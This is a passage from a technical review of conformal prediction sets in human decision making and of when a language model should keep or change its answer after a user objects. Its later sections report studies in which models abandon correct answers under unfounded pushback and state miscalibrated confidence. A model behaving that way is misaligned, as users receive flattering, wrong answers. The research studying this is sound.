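People who receive a prediction set may not follow the max-min rule, or any other fixed rule, so only experiments can show whether sets improve their decisions. The results depend on what the system lets people do with the set. Three designs are easy to confuse:

- **Advice:** the person sees the set but may choose any answer, inside or outside it.
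- **Restriction:** the person must choose from the set.
- **Trigger:** the system acts alone if the set contains one answer, and otherwise hands the case to a person.

A prediction set that omits the correct label may mislead someone who treats it as advice, but it guarantees a mistake when the person must choose from the set. Most of the controlled trials date from 2023 and 2024 and used classifiers that are small by current standards.

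### Sets as advice

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) compared conformal sets with lists of the model's three most likely answers. Participants identified objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, the sentiment of Reddit comments, or the type of thing a name in a sentence referred to. In each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw lists and 50 saw sets. The researchers ensured that sets and lists contained the right answer about equally often, but the sets averaged only 1.7 to 2.5 answers.

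People were more accurate with sets than with lists in all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations of participants' scores. Sets improved accuracy over no help by 0.8 to 1.0 standard deviations. In the sentiment task, accuracy was 59.1% with sets and 55.4% with lists. Sets did not consistently make people faster.

Sets helped most when they contained a single answer. In a follow-up on the sentiment task, Cresswell and colleagues used a less well-tuned method that raised the average set size from 2.49 to 2.77 and produced fewer one-answer sets, and accuracy fell to 56.9%. The main trial can't fully separate two possible reasons sets did better than lists: they are shorter on average, and their varying length shows how uncertain the model is.

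Prediction sets helped people, but the model alone did better than people with sets in two of the three tasks. The sentiment model alone was right 67.2% of the time.

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) compared prediction sets with displays that included the model's probabilities. The researchers divided 600 people equally between four displays: no predictions, the top prediction with its probability, the top ten predictions with their probabilities, and a 95% prediction set without probabilities. Each person labelled 16 images, 12 of which the researchers had corrupted with effects such as blur, snow or frost. Participants could search all 1,000 possible labels.

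Overall accuracy was 41% without predictions, 63% with one prediction, 64% with ten and 66% with prediction sets. The last three averages are similar, but results differed widely between kinds of image. "Hard" in the table means hard for the model.

| Images | Average labels per set | Top prediction | Top ten | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, hard, shorter sets | 8 | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
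| Corrupted, easy | 5 (shorter), 28 (longer) | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Corrupted, hard, shorter sets | 30 | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Corrupted, hard, longer sets | 91 | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

On easy images, the top prediction was always right, so a longer list could only distract people. On hard ordinary images, short prediction sets seemed to help, although the uncertainty intervals overlap. When the sets averaged about 51 labels, accuracy with them fell to 52.8%.

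The model's probabilities were well calibrated on ordinary images, so the results for those images come close to comparing prediction sets with calibrated percentages. But the displays also listed different numbers of answers, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the percentages. Zhang and colleagues leave a comparison with recalibrated probabilities to future work.

More recent experiments have studied other ways of showing confidence. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) compared calibrated rain forecasts with forecasts adjusted for the way people distort probabilities. *Learning to Trust* (2026) tested whether people learn from experience to correct an AI's overconfident, underconfident or reversed scores. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports that a poorly calibrated AI can improve people's own calibration, so people may not always learn the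 most from the most accurate percentages. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) assigned 192 people to see language model answers with no uncertainty information or with one of three levels of detail. None of these experiments settles whether people decide better with a set or with a calibrated percentage.

### What people can read from the size of a set

In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, people without help were less accurate on the examples for which the model produced larger sets. People who see a large set could therefore treat it as a sign that the case is hard and take more care.

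The length of a prediction set reflects how hard an image is for the model, which may differ from how hard it is for a person, so a long set doesn't necessarily mean that a person will struggle. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, people who saw no predictions correctly labelled 52.2% of the hard corrupted images with longer sets, but only 23.6% of those with shorter sets. Each category contained only ten images, so the difference may be due to chance.

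Hullman and colleagues warn that people may misread 95% coverage as the probability that the particular set in front of them contains the right answer, as they often do with confidence intervals. Coverage can also vary with set size. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, coverage on ordinary images was close to 95% or above in every size range they report, but this depended on their method and data.

Corrupted images differ from the calibration data, so the guarantee no longer applied to them. The sets still grew long enough to contain the right label for 90% of the hard corrupted images in the trial. The top-ten lists contained it for 60% of those images with shorter sets and only 20% of those with longer sets, which explains why sets did better than lists on these images.

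However, people were no more accurate with the longer sets than with no predictions (51.1% against 52.2%), and seeing only the top prediction made them less accurate than seeing none in both hard corrupted categories. Zhang and colleagues suggest that withholding predictions may sometimes be best. Their trial does not cover the more dangerous case of a model that is confidently wrong on unfamiliar inputs and produces short sets that omit the right answer.

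### Sets as a restriction

In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) tested whether people are more accurate when they must choose a label from the prediction set than when they may also choose one outside it. Their 2,751 participants made 194,407 choices about noisy photographs in 16 categories. Unaided people were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier was right 84.8% of the time. Requiring people to choose from the set gave higher accuracy at every competitive error rate.

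People who are allowed to answer outside the prediction set can be right when the set omits the correct answer, but they can also reject a set that contains it. In the version that allowed this, correct answers from outside the set were less common than wrong answers on cases whose sets contained the correct answer. This comparison only partly explains the result, because some of those wrong answers may have been in the set, and restricting people to the set would not have prevented them.

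When people must choose from the prediction set, their accuracy equals the coverage multiplied by their accuracy when the set contains the truth. With 90% coverage, people who are right 76% of the time on their own must be right 84.4% of the time on the covered cases to match that accuracy. Lower coverage makes the sets smaller and the choices easier, but it also makes more mistakes unavoidable.

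Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez therefore search for the error rate at which people are most accurate, instead of fixing it in advance. They assume that a person who picks the right answer from a set would also pick it from any smaller set that still contains it. Someone who chooses correctly from five options would then also succeed with every smaller set that contains the right answer and fail with the rest. With 120 possible thresholds, about seven well-chosen trials give information about all of them.

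Restricting people to the prediction set can raise average accuracy and still cause new mistakes. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) defines harm as a person getting a case wrong with the system that they would have got right alone. Under the same assumption, this happens exactly when the person would have been right alone and the set omits the correct answer. If people alone are right on 76% of cases and the sets omit the correct answer in 10%, independently, the harm rate is 7.6%. Designers can estimate this rate from people's unaided answers and use conformal risk control to limit it before anyone uses the system. The researchers found a trade-off between reducing harm and raising accuracy in data from two human studies.

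Restricting people's options also helps when they make a series of decisions. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played a game about containing wildfires. When an AI agent narrowed their options, players did about 30% better than people playing alone and over 2% better than the agent. The agent was already far better than unaided people, so the 2% is the better measure of what human judgement added.

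### Sets as a trigger for handing over

The evidence on triggers is more limited. According to Cresswell and colleagues, Babbar and co-authors (2022) combined sets with a policy that hands some cases to a person, and tested the combination with people on images picked by hand to highlight its advantages. The results may therefore not apply to ordinary cases. *Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 method by Tasar that hands over every case whose set does not contain exactly one answer. The evaluation of that method used random labels in place of the human decision maker, so it can't show whether handing cases over improves decisions.

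Marginal coverage is a weak basis for letting a system act alone. Suppose the system does so whenever a prediction set contains one answer, half of all sets contain one answer, and coverage is 90%. If every miss falls among the one-answer sets, the system is right only 80% of the time when it acts alone. A designer needs to check accuracy on these sets directly, and within each group that matters.

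A trigger also removes the cases where advice helped most, those whose set had one answer, and leaves people with the longer sets. The average gains from the advice trials therefore probably overstate how much sets would help people with the remaining cases.

### When equal coverage makes the benefits less equal

Group-conditional methods give larger sets to groups on which the model performs poorly. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested how this affects people's decisions. In three tasks with 200 participants each, people saw either no set or a set produced with a single threshold, with a separate threshold for each group, or with a method that fixes the average set size. The sets were given as advice and had a target coverage of 90%.

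The researchers measured each group's benefit by how much the sets multiplied the odds of a correct answer. The table shows the ratio of the most-helped group's benefit to the least-helped group's, so 1 means equal benefit.

| Task and groups | Set-size gap, one threshold | Set-size gap, separate thresholds | Benefit ratio, one threshold | Benefit ratio, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
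| Occupation from a photograph, by age | 0.75 | 3.16 | 1.26 | 1.51 |
| Occupation from a biography, by gender | 0.03 | 0.43 | 1.12 | 1.33 |
| Emotion from a voice, by gender | 0.07 | 0.71 | 1.01 | 1.28 |

Separate thresholds made coverage more similar across groups but made the benefits more unequal in all three tasks. They multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.37 for photographs of younger people and by 0.91 for photographs of older people. Someone who is right 60% of the time unaided would then be right 67% of the time on photographs of younger people and 58% of the time on photographs of older people.

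The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Each condition had only 50 people, and the benefit ratio cannot fall below 1, so chance tends to push it up. The apparent harm to older people was not statistically significant.

Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalising set sizes instead of coverage, but their own data show that this may not be enough. In the biography task, under the method with a fixed average size, set sizes for women and men differed by only 0.01 answers, yet the benefit ratio was 1.34, about the same as with separate thresholds.

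Liu and colleagues used language models in place of people to extend the comparison to five conformal methods and a fourth dataset. The simulations reproduced the order of the two methods in all three human tasks, but not the size of the difference. With separate thresholds in the voice task, the most-helped group's benefit exceeded the least-helped group's by 28% for people and 79% for the language model. On all four datasets, benefits tended to be more unequal under methods with smaller coverage gaps and more equal under methods with smaller set-size gaps. One of the fairer methods clusters labels of similar difficulty and gives each cluster one threshold for everyone. Liu and colleagues present these simulations as a cheap first check that does not replace studies with people.

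Equal coverage is still useful despite these results, which concern average accuracy when sets are advice. Both studies also used disjoint groups. When people must choose from the set, a group's accuracy can't exceed its coverage, and in medicine a set that omits a dangerous diagnosis may do more harm than one that is too long. Shrinking a harder group's sets to the size of everyone else's would also hide the model's weakness on that group. Giving that group short, reliable sets requires a better model or score.

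### From fixed labels to open-ended conversation

In the labelling trials, participants saw the image, text or recording themselves and chose from a known list of labels with one correct answer. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine has no such list and may have no independent evidence for judging the answer. Several answers may be acceptable, and a reply may mix true claims with false ones.

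Participants in Cresswell and colleagues' trial also got unusually good feedback. They had 20 practice examples and saw the correct answer after every choice, so they could learn how far to trust the sets. Chatbot users often never find out whether an answer was right. But they can ask follow-up questions, add facts the model lacked, and read its reasons, which may persuade them even when the answer is wrong. Experiments that show people only a list of labels don't test the effects of these interactions.

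Most participants were also online recruits without specialist knowledge. Straitouri and colleagues cite some evidence from professionals, a study by Jain and co-authors on a Google tool that suggests several possible skin conditions. The tool improved doctors' and nurses' diagnoses in one of every eight to ten cases. But it, too, lists named conditions for a case the clinician can examine, which is much closer to image labelling than to a conversation.

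## Deciding whether to defer to a user who disagrees

In most of the labelling trials, the person made the final decision. In a conversation, the model has to respond if the user rejects its answer, A, and proposes another, B. The model can keep A, switch to B, or treat the question as open by presenting both answers and looking for more evidence.

### Two rules for one disagreement

Write $p_A$ and $p_B$ for the probabilities that A and B are right, $c_Y$ for the cost of wrongly yielding when A is right, and $c_H$ for the cost of wrongly holding when B is right. If neither answer is right, assume that holding and yielding are equally bad. The model should then hold if

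$$p_A\,c_Y > p_B\,c_H.$$

In the earlier four-option example, the two most likely answers had probabilities of 0.55 and 0.32. If the model gave the first, A, and the user prefers the second, B, the model should keep its answer when the two possible mistakes are equally harmful. It should defer when wrongly keeping A would be more than about 1.7 times as harmful as wrongly switching to B. That could easily be the case if A is a drug dose from the model's memory and B is a lower dose that the user reads from a label.

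Leaving the question open also carries a loss, such as the time a search takes. If a search would settle the matter, the model should search whenever the loss from searching is less than both $p_A c_Y$ and $p_B c_H$. If each mistake has a loss of 1 and a search has a loss of 0.1, the model should search when $p_A$ is 0.55 and $p_B$ is 0.32, but hold when they are 0.97 and 0.02.

Calibrated confidence in the model's own answer gives only $p_A$, the probability that A is correct. Since $p_B$ can't exceed $1-p_A$, this is enough to justify holding rather than yielding if $p_A c_Y > (1-p_A)\,c_H$. When the two errors are equally bad, that means a confidence above 50%. At lower confidence, the decision also requires a calibrated probability that B is correct.

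The model keeps its answer, A, if the prediction set contains only A, and treats the question as open if the set also contains the user's answer, B. Under the earlier threshold of 0.7, which includes answers with a probability of at least 0.3, the set is {A, B} and the question is open. If B's probability were 0.29, the set would be {A} and the model would keep its answer, even if wrongly keeping it were a hundred times worse than wrongly yielding. The calibration data and the permitted error rate determine the cut-off, regardless of how bad each mistake would be. Sets designed for a value-at-risk user do take this into account, but someone has to rebuild them whenever it changes. If a set contains A and C but not B, it is evidence against the user's answer but doesn't establish that the model's is right.

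The set rule is simpler to use because it doesn't require quantifying losses or estimating $p_B$. Its weakness is the scope of its coverage guarantee.

### Coverage and the accuracy of one-answer sets

Suppose a conformal method gives these results on 1,000 questions.

| Sets | Questions | Sets containing the right answer | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 700 | 602 | 86% |
| Two answers | 300 | 298 | 99.3% |
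| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

Coverage is exactly 90%, but the model would hold firm only on the 700 questions with one-answer sets, and it is right on just 86% of those because they account for 98 of the 100 misses. This is close to the worst case for a system that acts alone on one-answer sets, in which all 100 misses fall on those questions and accuracy on them is 85.7%.

Requiring 90% coverage within each domain doesn't solve this, because the same imbalance can occur inside a domain. Multivalid coverage doesn't solve it either, but Noarov and colleagues' coverage guarantee for each set size does.

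Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, reports coverage and single-answer accuracy separately. The method samples a system's answers to the same question several times, for example ten, and ranks the distinct answers by frequency. It then uses labelled questions to find how far down the ranking the first acceptable answer usually lies. Single-answer accuracy, the share of questions on which the most frequent answer is acceptable, ranged from 66.5% for GPT-4.1-nano on MMLU to 96.8% for GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA.

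In that work, the conformal set is guaranteed, with probability at least 90%, to contain an acceptable answer or carry a flag that the right answer may be missing from the samples. For GPT-4.1-nano on MMLU, a 90% target requires the set to include at least the top two answers. When all the samples agree, there is no second answer to include, so the method raises the flag. As Mouzouni points out, the guarantee is then weak for individual questions. The flag appears on every question where the model is most consistent, so it can't help the model decide when to keep its answer.

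### The objection is evidence

Suppose a model has a calibrated confidence of 0.8 in its answer, and users object to 15% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the answer is right after an objection is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.15}{0.8 \times 0.15 + 0.2 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.12}{0.24} = 0.5.$$

The original figure of 0.8 was correct over all answers with that confidence, but it is 30 percentage points too high for the answers users dispute. Those are the only answers where the model has to decide whether to defer.

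B is still less likely than A after the objection, because the other 50% covers B and every other alternative. If users who object to a wrong answer name the right one 70% of the time, $p_B$ is 0.35, and the model should keep answer A if wrongly keeping it and wrongly switching to B are equally bad.

The one-answer sets look worse under the same objection rates. Users would dispute about 90 of the 602 right answers and 59 of the 98 wrong ones. When the model keeps its answer after an objection, it is right only 61% of the time, although the sets have 90% coverage overall.

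"The user objects" must therefore be a group in the calibration data. Multicalibration allows this because the system can see an objection without knowing the right answer. The group must also be crossed with domain, since objections are more informative in some domains than in others. If users object to 30% of right medical answers and 40% of wrong ones, an objection lowers a confidence of 0.8 only to 0.75. Listing "objects" and "medical" as separate groups may leave confidence miscalibrated where they overlap, as in the four-cell examples.

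Estimating accuracy where the groups intersect takes a lot of data. At these rates, 1,000 labelled medical conversations with a confidence of 0.8 contain about 320 objections. If the conversations were instead spread over ten confidence levels, each level would have around 32 objections, and chance would typically move its observed accuracy by about 8 percentage points.

The objections also have to come from real users. If every answer is challenged in a test, right or wrong, the objections don't indicate whether an answer is right, and a system corrected using them would learn to ignore objections. Objection rates may change after deployment, for instance if users discover that the model gives way easily, so the correction has to be refitted to new data from time to time.

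*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) gives a formal argument for conditioning on the person's view. In its setting, the person makes the decision using both their own confidence and the model's. The paper proves that, even when the model's confidence is perfectly calibrated, in some cases anyone who follows the natural rule of trusting higher confidence values more will fall short of the best possible decisions.

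Suppose a model gives some claims a probability of 60% and others 55%, and that half of the users who see each figure are inclined to believe the claim and half doubt it.

| Stated probability | True when the user is inclined to believe it | True when the user is doubtful | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| 55% | 50% | 60% | 55% |

Both stated figures are calibrated, but a doubtful user would do best to accept the claims stated at 55% and reject those stated at 60%. The user could not work this out from the figures alone.

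Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that multicalibration with respect to the person's own confidence prevents such reversals, up to the tolerance. Some policy that trusts higher figures more is then close to optimal, with a loss proportional to the tolerance. Their data suggest that people decide better when the two kinds of confidence are aligned, although a comparison across four different decision tasks is weak evidence. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) reports a later experiment on the same idea. Participants in a card game guessed whether a card was red, and one version of the AI's confidence was multicalibrated against their own. Their final guesses followed both their own confidence and the AI's.

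*Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) is an earlier attempt to use the user's view directly. It modifies Platt scaling to take in the user's suggested answer and how confident the user sounds. This improved the model's probabilities when the users' own confidence was calibrated, but the results were less conclusive when it wasn't. This is what we would expect from Bayes' rule, since a user's confidence is evidence only if it varies with the truth.

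### What pushback does to a model's own confidence

A language model may already adjust its confidence when a user objects, but experiments show that it often adjusts by the wrong amount. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, compared models with an ideal Bayesian observer. Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for each of 2,000 cities. It then received advice attributed to another model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, and answered again. In half of the conditions, the prompt hid Gemma's first answer.

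If the first answer has a probability of 0.8 and an adviser with 70% accuracy picks the other option, the ideal new probability is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.63.$$

When its first answer was hidden, Gemma changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as the ideal observer after opposing advice, but only 1.10 times as much after supporting advice. In the example, a drop 2.58 times the ideal size would lower the probability to 0.37 and reverse the answer. Advice with a stated accuracy of 50% is no better than a coin toss on a two-option question, yet Gemma usually followed it when its initial confidence was below 77%.

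Showing the model its own earlier answer had the opposite effect. Gemma changed its answer after opposing advice 85.0% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 39.2% of the time when it was shown. Showing the answer without any advice left the model overconfident by 21 percentage points. The earlier answer is always visible in a real conversation, so the two biases partly offset each other, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel in every domain.

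Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on calibration in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*. They asked three open models factual questions and then replied with randomly chosen persuasive messages. They computed the average gap between confidence and accuracy across confidence bins, which the table gives in percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA.

| Confidence | First answer | After one objection | All turns pooled |
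|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 6.4 | 26.4 | 9.4 |
| Correction fitted to all turns together | 6.6 | 21.3 | 8.4 |
| Correction fitted to each turn | 5.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 |

The second row has the same problem as a single correction for all domains. Its pooled error is moderate, but its confidence is unreliable after an objection. The correction in the third row is a small neural network that takes the model's internal state as input and learns to match the accuracy observed at each turn and confidence level. In effect, it treats each turn as a group. Among conversations in which the uncorrected confidence rose after the objection, an average of 23.7% across three datasets went from a right answer to a wrong one.

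Because these messages followed right and wrong answers alike, the correction reflects how the model reacts to pressure but not how often real users are right when they object, which a deployed system also needs to account for. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) finds that widely used confidence methods do not reliably stay calibrated as a conversation proceeds, and describes the problem as far from solved.

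Prediction sets have the same vulnerability. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) set thresholds using answers that models gave on their own. Coverage fell from 90% to 74% once the models read unanimous wrong statements.

It doesn't follow that models should ignore objections. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee counted the wrong answers that models repaired as well as the right ones they abandoned. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked four open models multiple-choice questions and replied to every answer, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" If $a$ is the initial accuracy, $k$ the share of right answers that the model abandons and $c$ the share of wrong answers that it corrects, accuracy changes by

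$$(1-a)\,c - a\,k,$$

so a challenge helps exactly when $a$ is below $c/(c+k)$.

Qwen3-4B answered 66.0% of 1,000 MMLU questions correctly before it was challenged. When it could write up to 1,024 tokens (word fragments) before its final answer, it abandoned 13.6% of its right answers and corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones, and accuracy rose by 5.7 points. With only 96 tokens, it abandoned 8.4% and corrected 12.3%, and accuracy fell slightly below its initial level. The challenge contained no information, so the gain must have come from the extra reasoning it prompted.

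The break-even accuracy in the longer version is 76%. In a domain where the model was right 90% of the time, the same rates would lower accuracy by about 8 points. But the rates vary. On a set of school science questions, Qwen3-4B abandoned only 3.6% of its right answers and had a break-even accuracy of 93%.

High confidence only partly protected right answers. Even with long replies, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the right answers to which it assigned at least 90% confidence. Lee also altered the model's internal activations to make it change its answers less often. When answers were read off before any reasoning, this stopped the model from abandoning right answers but cut corrections of wrong ones from 13.8% to 1.5%, leaving accuracy unchanged. Making a model less likely to change any answer is therefore a poor substitute for identifying when it is right. A better approach is to let it reconsider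 fully and then apply a correction fitted to answers that real users have disputed.

### Controlling errors among the answers a model gives

A guarantee for the cases where the model holds firm requires controlling the error rate among those cases. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) does this for single answers by giving each answer an uncertainty score and letting the model answer only when the score is below a chosen threshold.

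1. Score the model's answers to the calibration questions and label each one right or wrong.
2. For each candidate threshold, count the answers that pass and the errors among them.
3. Compute an upper confidence bound on the true error rate among answers that pass.
4. Use the loosest threshold whose bound is at most the target $\alpha$. If there is none, report that the target is unattainable.

Suppose 500 answers pass a threshold and 35 of them are wrong, an observed error rate of 7%. The exact 95% upper bound for a binomial proportion is about 9.2%, so the threshold meets a 10% target. Hoeffding's inequality is simpler but looser, and the threshold would miss the target under its bound of 12.5%. Testing $K$ thresholds increases the chance that one meets the target by luck, so to keep the total chance of failure within $\delta$, each test is allowed only $\delta/K$. The theorem is that,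 with probability at least $1-\delta$, the method returns either no threshold or one whose true error rate is at most $\alpha$.

The experiments covered seven older open models, with 100 random splits into calibration and test questions. The uncertainty score was semantic entropy, which measures how much ten sampled answers differ in meaning. The table gives results using the exact bound, with the share of questions answered in brackets.

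| Model and dataset | Error with no abstention | Error at 5% target | Error at 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, CommonsenseQA | 21.2% | 4.3% (57.2%) | 9.2% (76.6%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CommonsenseQA | 27.1% | 4.1% (39.1%) | 9.0% (60.8%) |
| Vicuna 13B, CommonsenseQA | 34.7% | 5.5% (4.1%) | 7.1% (13.2%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 12.5% | 3.7% (39.0%) | 9.1% (83.3%) |

For Vicuna at the 5% target, 86 of the 100 splits produced no threshold, and the other 14 had an average error above the target. This is consistent with the theorem, because returning no threshold counts as a success. But a designer who obtains a threshold only after several attempts on different data has a weaker guarantee than the theorem states. The experiments also tested every observed score at the full $\delta$, which is less strict than the theorem requires.

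The guarantee averages over all accepted answers, so it doesn't apply to the disputed ones alone. A system could run the same procedure separately on disputed answers in each domain, where accepting an answer would mean keeping it despite the user's disagreement. With a single candidate threshold, each domain would need at least 29 accepted disputed answers with no errors to certify a 10% limit at 95% confidence, and 59 for a 5% limit. Many domains would have no certified threshold, and in those the model should treat the question as open.

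Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, start from the other end. They fix how often the model answers, using an ordinary conformal quantile of the uncertainty scores, and then work out how often those answers are right:

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{right} \mid \text{answers}) = \frac{\mathbb{P}(\text{answers} \mid \text{right})\;\mathbb{P}(\text{right})}{\mathbb{P}(\text{answers})}.$$

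If a model is right on 60% of questions, answers half of them, and answers 75% of those it would get right, its answers are right 90% of the time. Across six datasets, an uncertainty score based on the model's internal representations gave an average accuracy of 75.0% on the questions answered, the highest of the methods compared. The derivation substitutes the accuracy observed on the calibration questions for the true accuracy, so the correctness bound doesn't account for sampling error. The bound also gives the designer an expected accuracy instead of enforcing a limit, which suits a system that has to answer a certain share of questions.

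Both methods depend on the uncertainty score rating wrong answers as more uncertain than right ones. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, show where this fails. They tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on general, biomedical and medical questions. For Qwen3 4B on TriviaQA, many wrong answers had a semantic entropy of zero because every sample gave the same wrong answer. No threshold on that score can separate these from right answers that the model also repeats every time.

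Abstention therefore can't reduce the error rate below a certain minimum. With Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, the entropy methods could not keep errors below 15% while answering more than a trivial share of questions. Phillips and colleagues added a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal state whether its answer is right. Combining the classifier with the entropy methods generally allowed stricter error targets and kept the actual error rate closer to them. On the open-ended medical questions, which were the hardest, adding the classifier to semantic entropy didn't reliably help.

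When a user disagrees with a model, the model's most harmful errors are the ones it makes confidently and consistently, because it will keep its answer despite the objection. That objection can expose these errors, since the user may make different mistakes from the model.

### Medical questions with missing facts

Sometimes neither A nor B can be justified, because the question lacks information the answer depends on. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested whether models detect this. They took multiple-choice questions from a US medical licensing exam collection and from AMBOSS, a private set of clinical questions, and made four versions of each. Two versions contained all the facts, and in the other two a language model had removed details needed for the answer. One version of each kind included an explicit option to abstain. They used 30% of the questions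 to calibrate 90% prediction sets and tested on the rest.

Larger prediction sets tended to go with lower accuracy, so set size gives some warning of error. But adding the abstention option generally enlarged the sets much more than removing essential facts did. Examples in the prompt and step-by-step reasoning made little difference, and switching on a built-in reasoning mode in Qwen models made them slightly less likely to abstain.

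Human annotators also judged a sample of the incomplete questions and considered abstention appropriate for 77.6% of them. The model abstained on only 13.2% of the questions where the annotators thought it should, and they agreed with 71.4% of its abstentions. Machcha and colleagues take the 71.4% as a sign that the model rarely abstains unnecessarily, but abstaining at random would have been appropriate 77.6% of the time. All the percentages are consistent with a sample of 49 questions and seven abstentions, five of them appropriate, which is too few to tell whether the model's choices were better than chance.

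A user who disputes a medical answer may know a relevant fact that the question left out, such as an allergy or another medicine. Asking why they disagree is then more useful than choosing between answers A and B. Adding the fact changes the question, so the probability or prediction set the model computed for the original question no longer applies.
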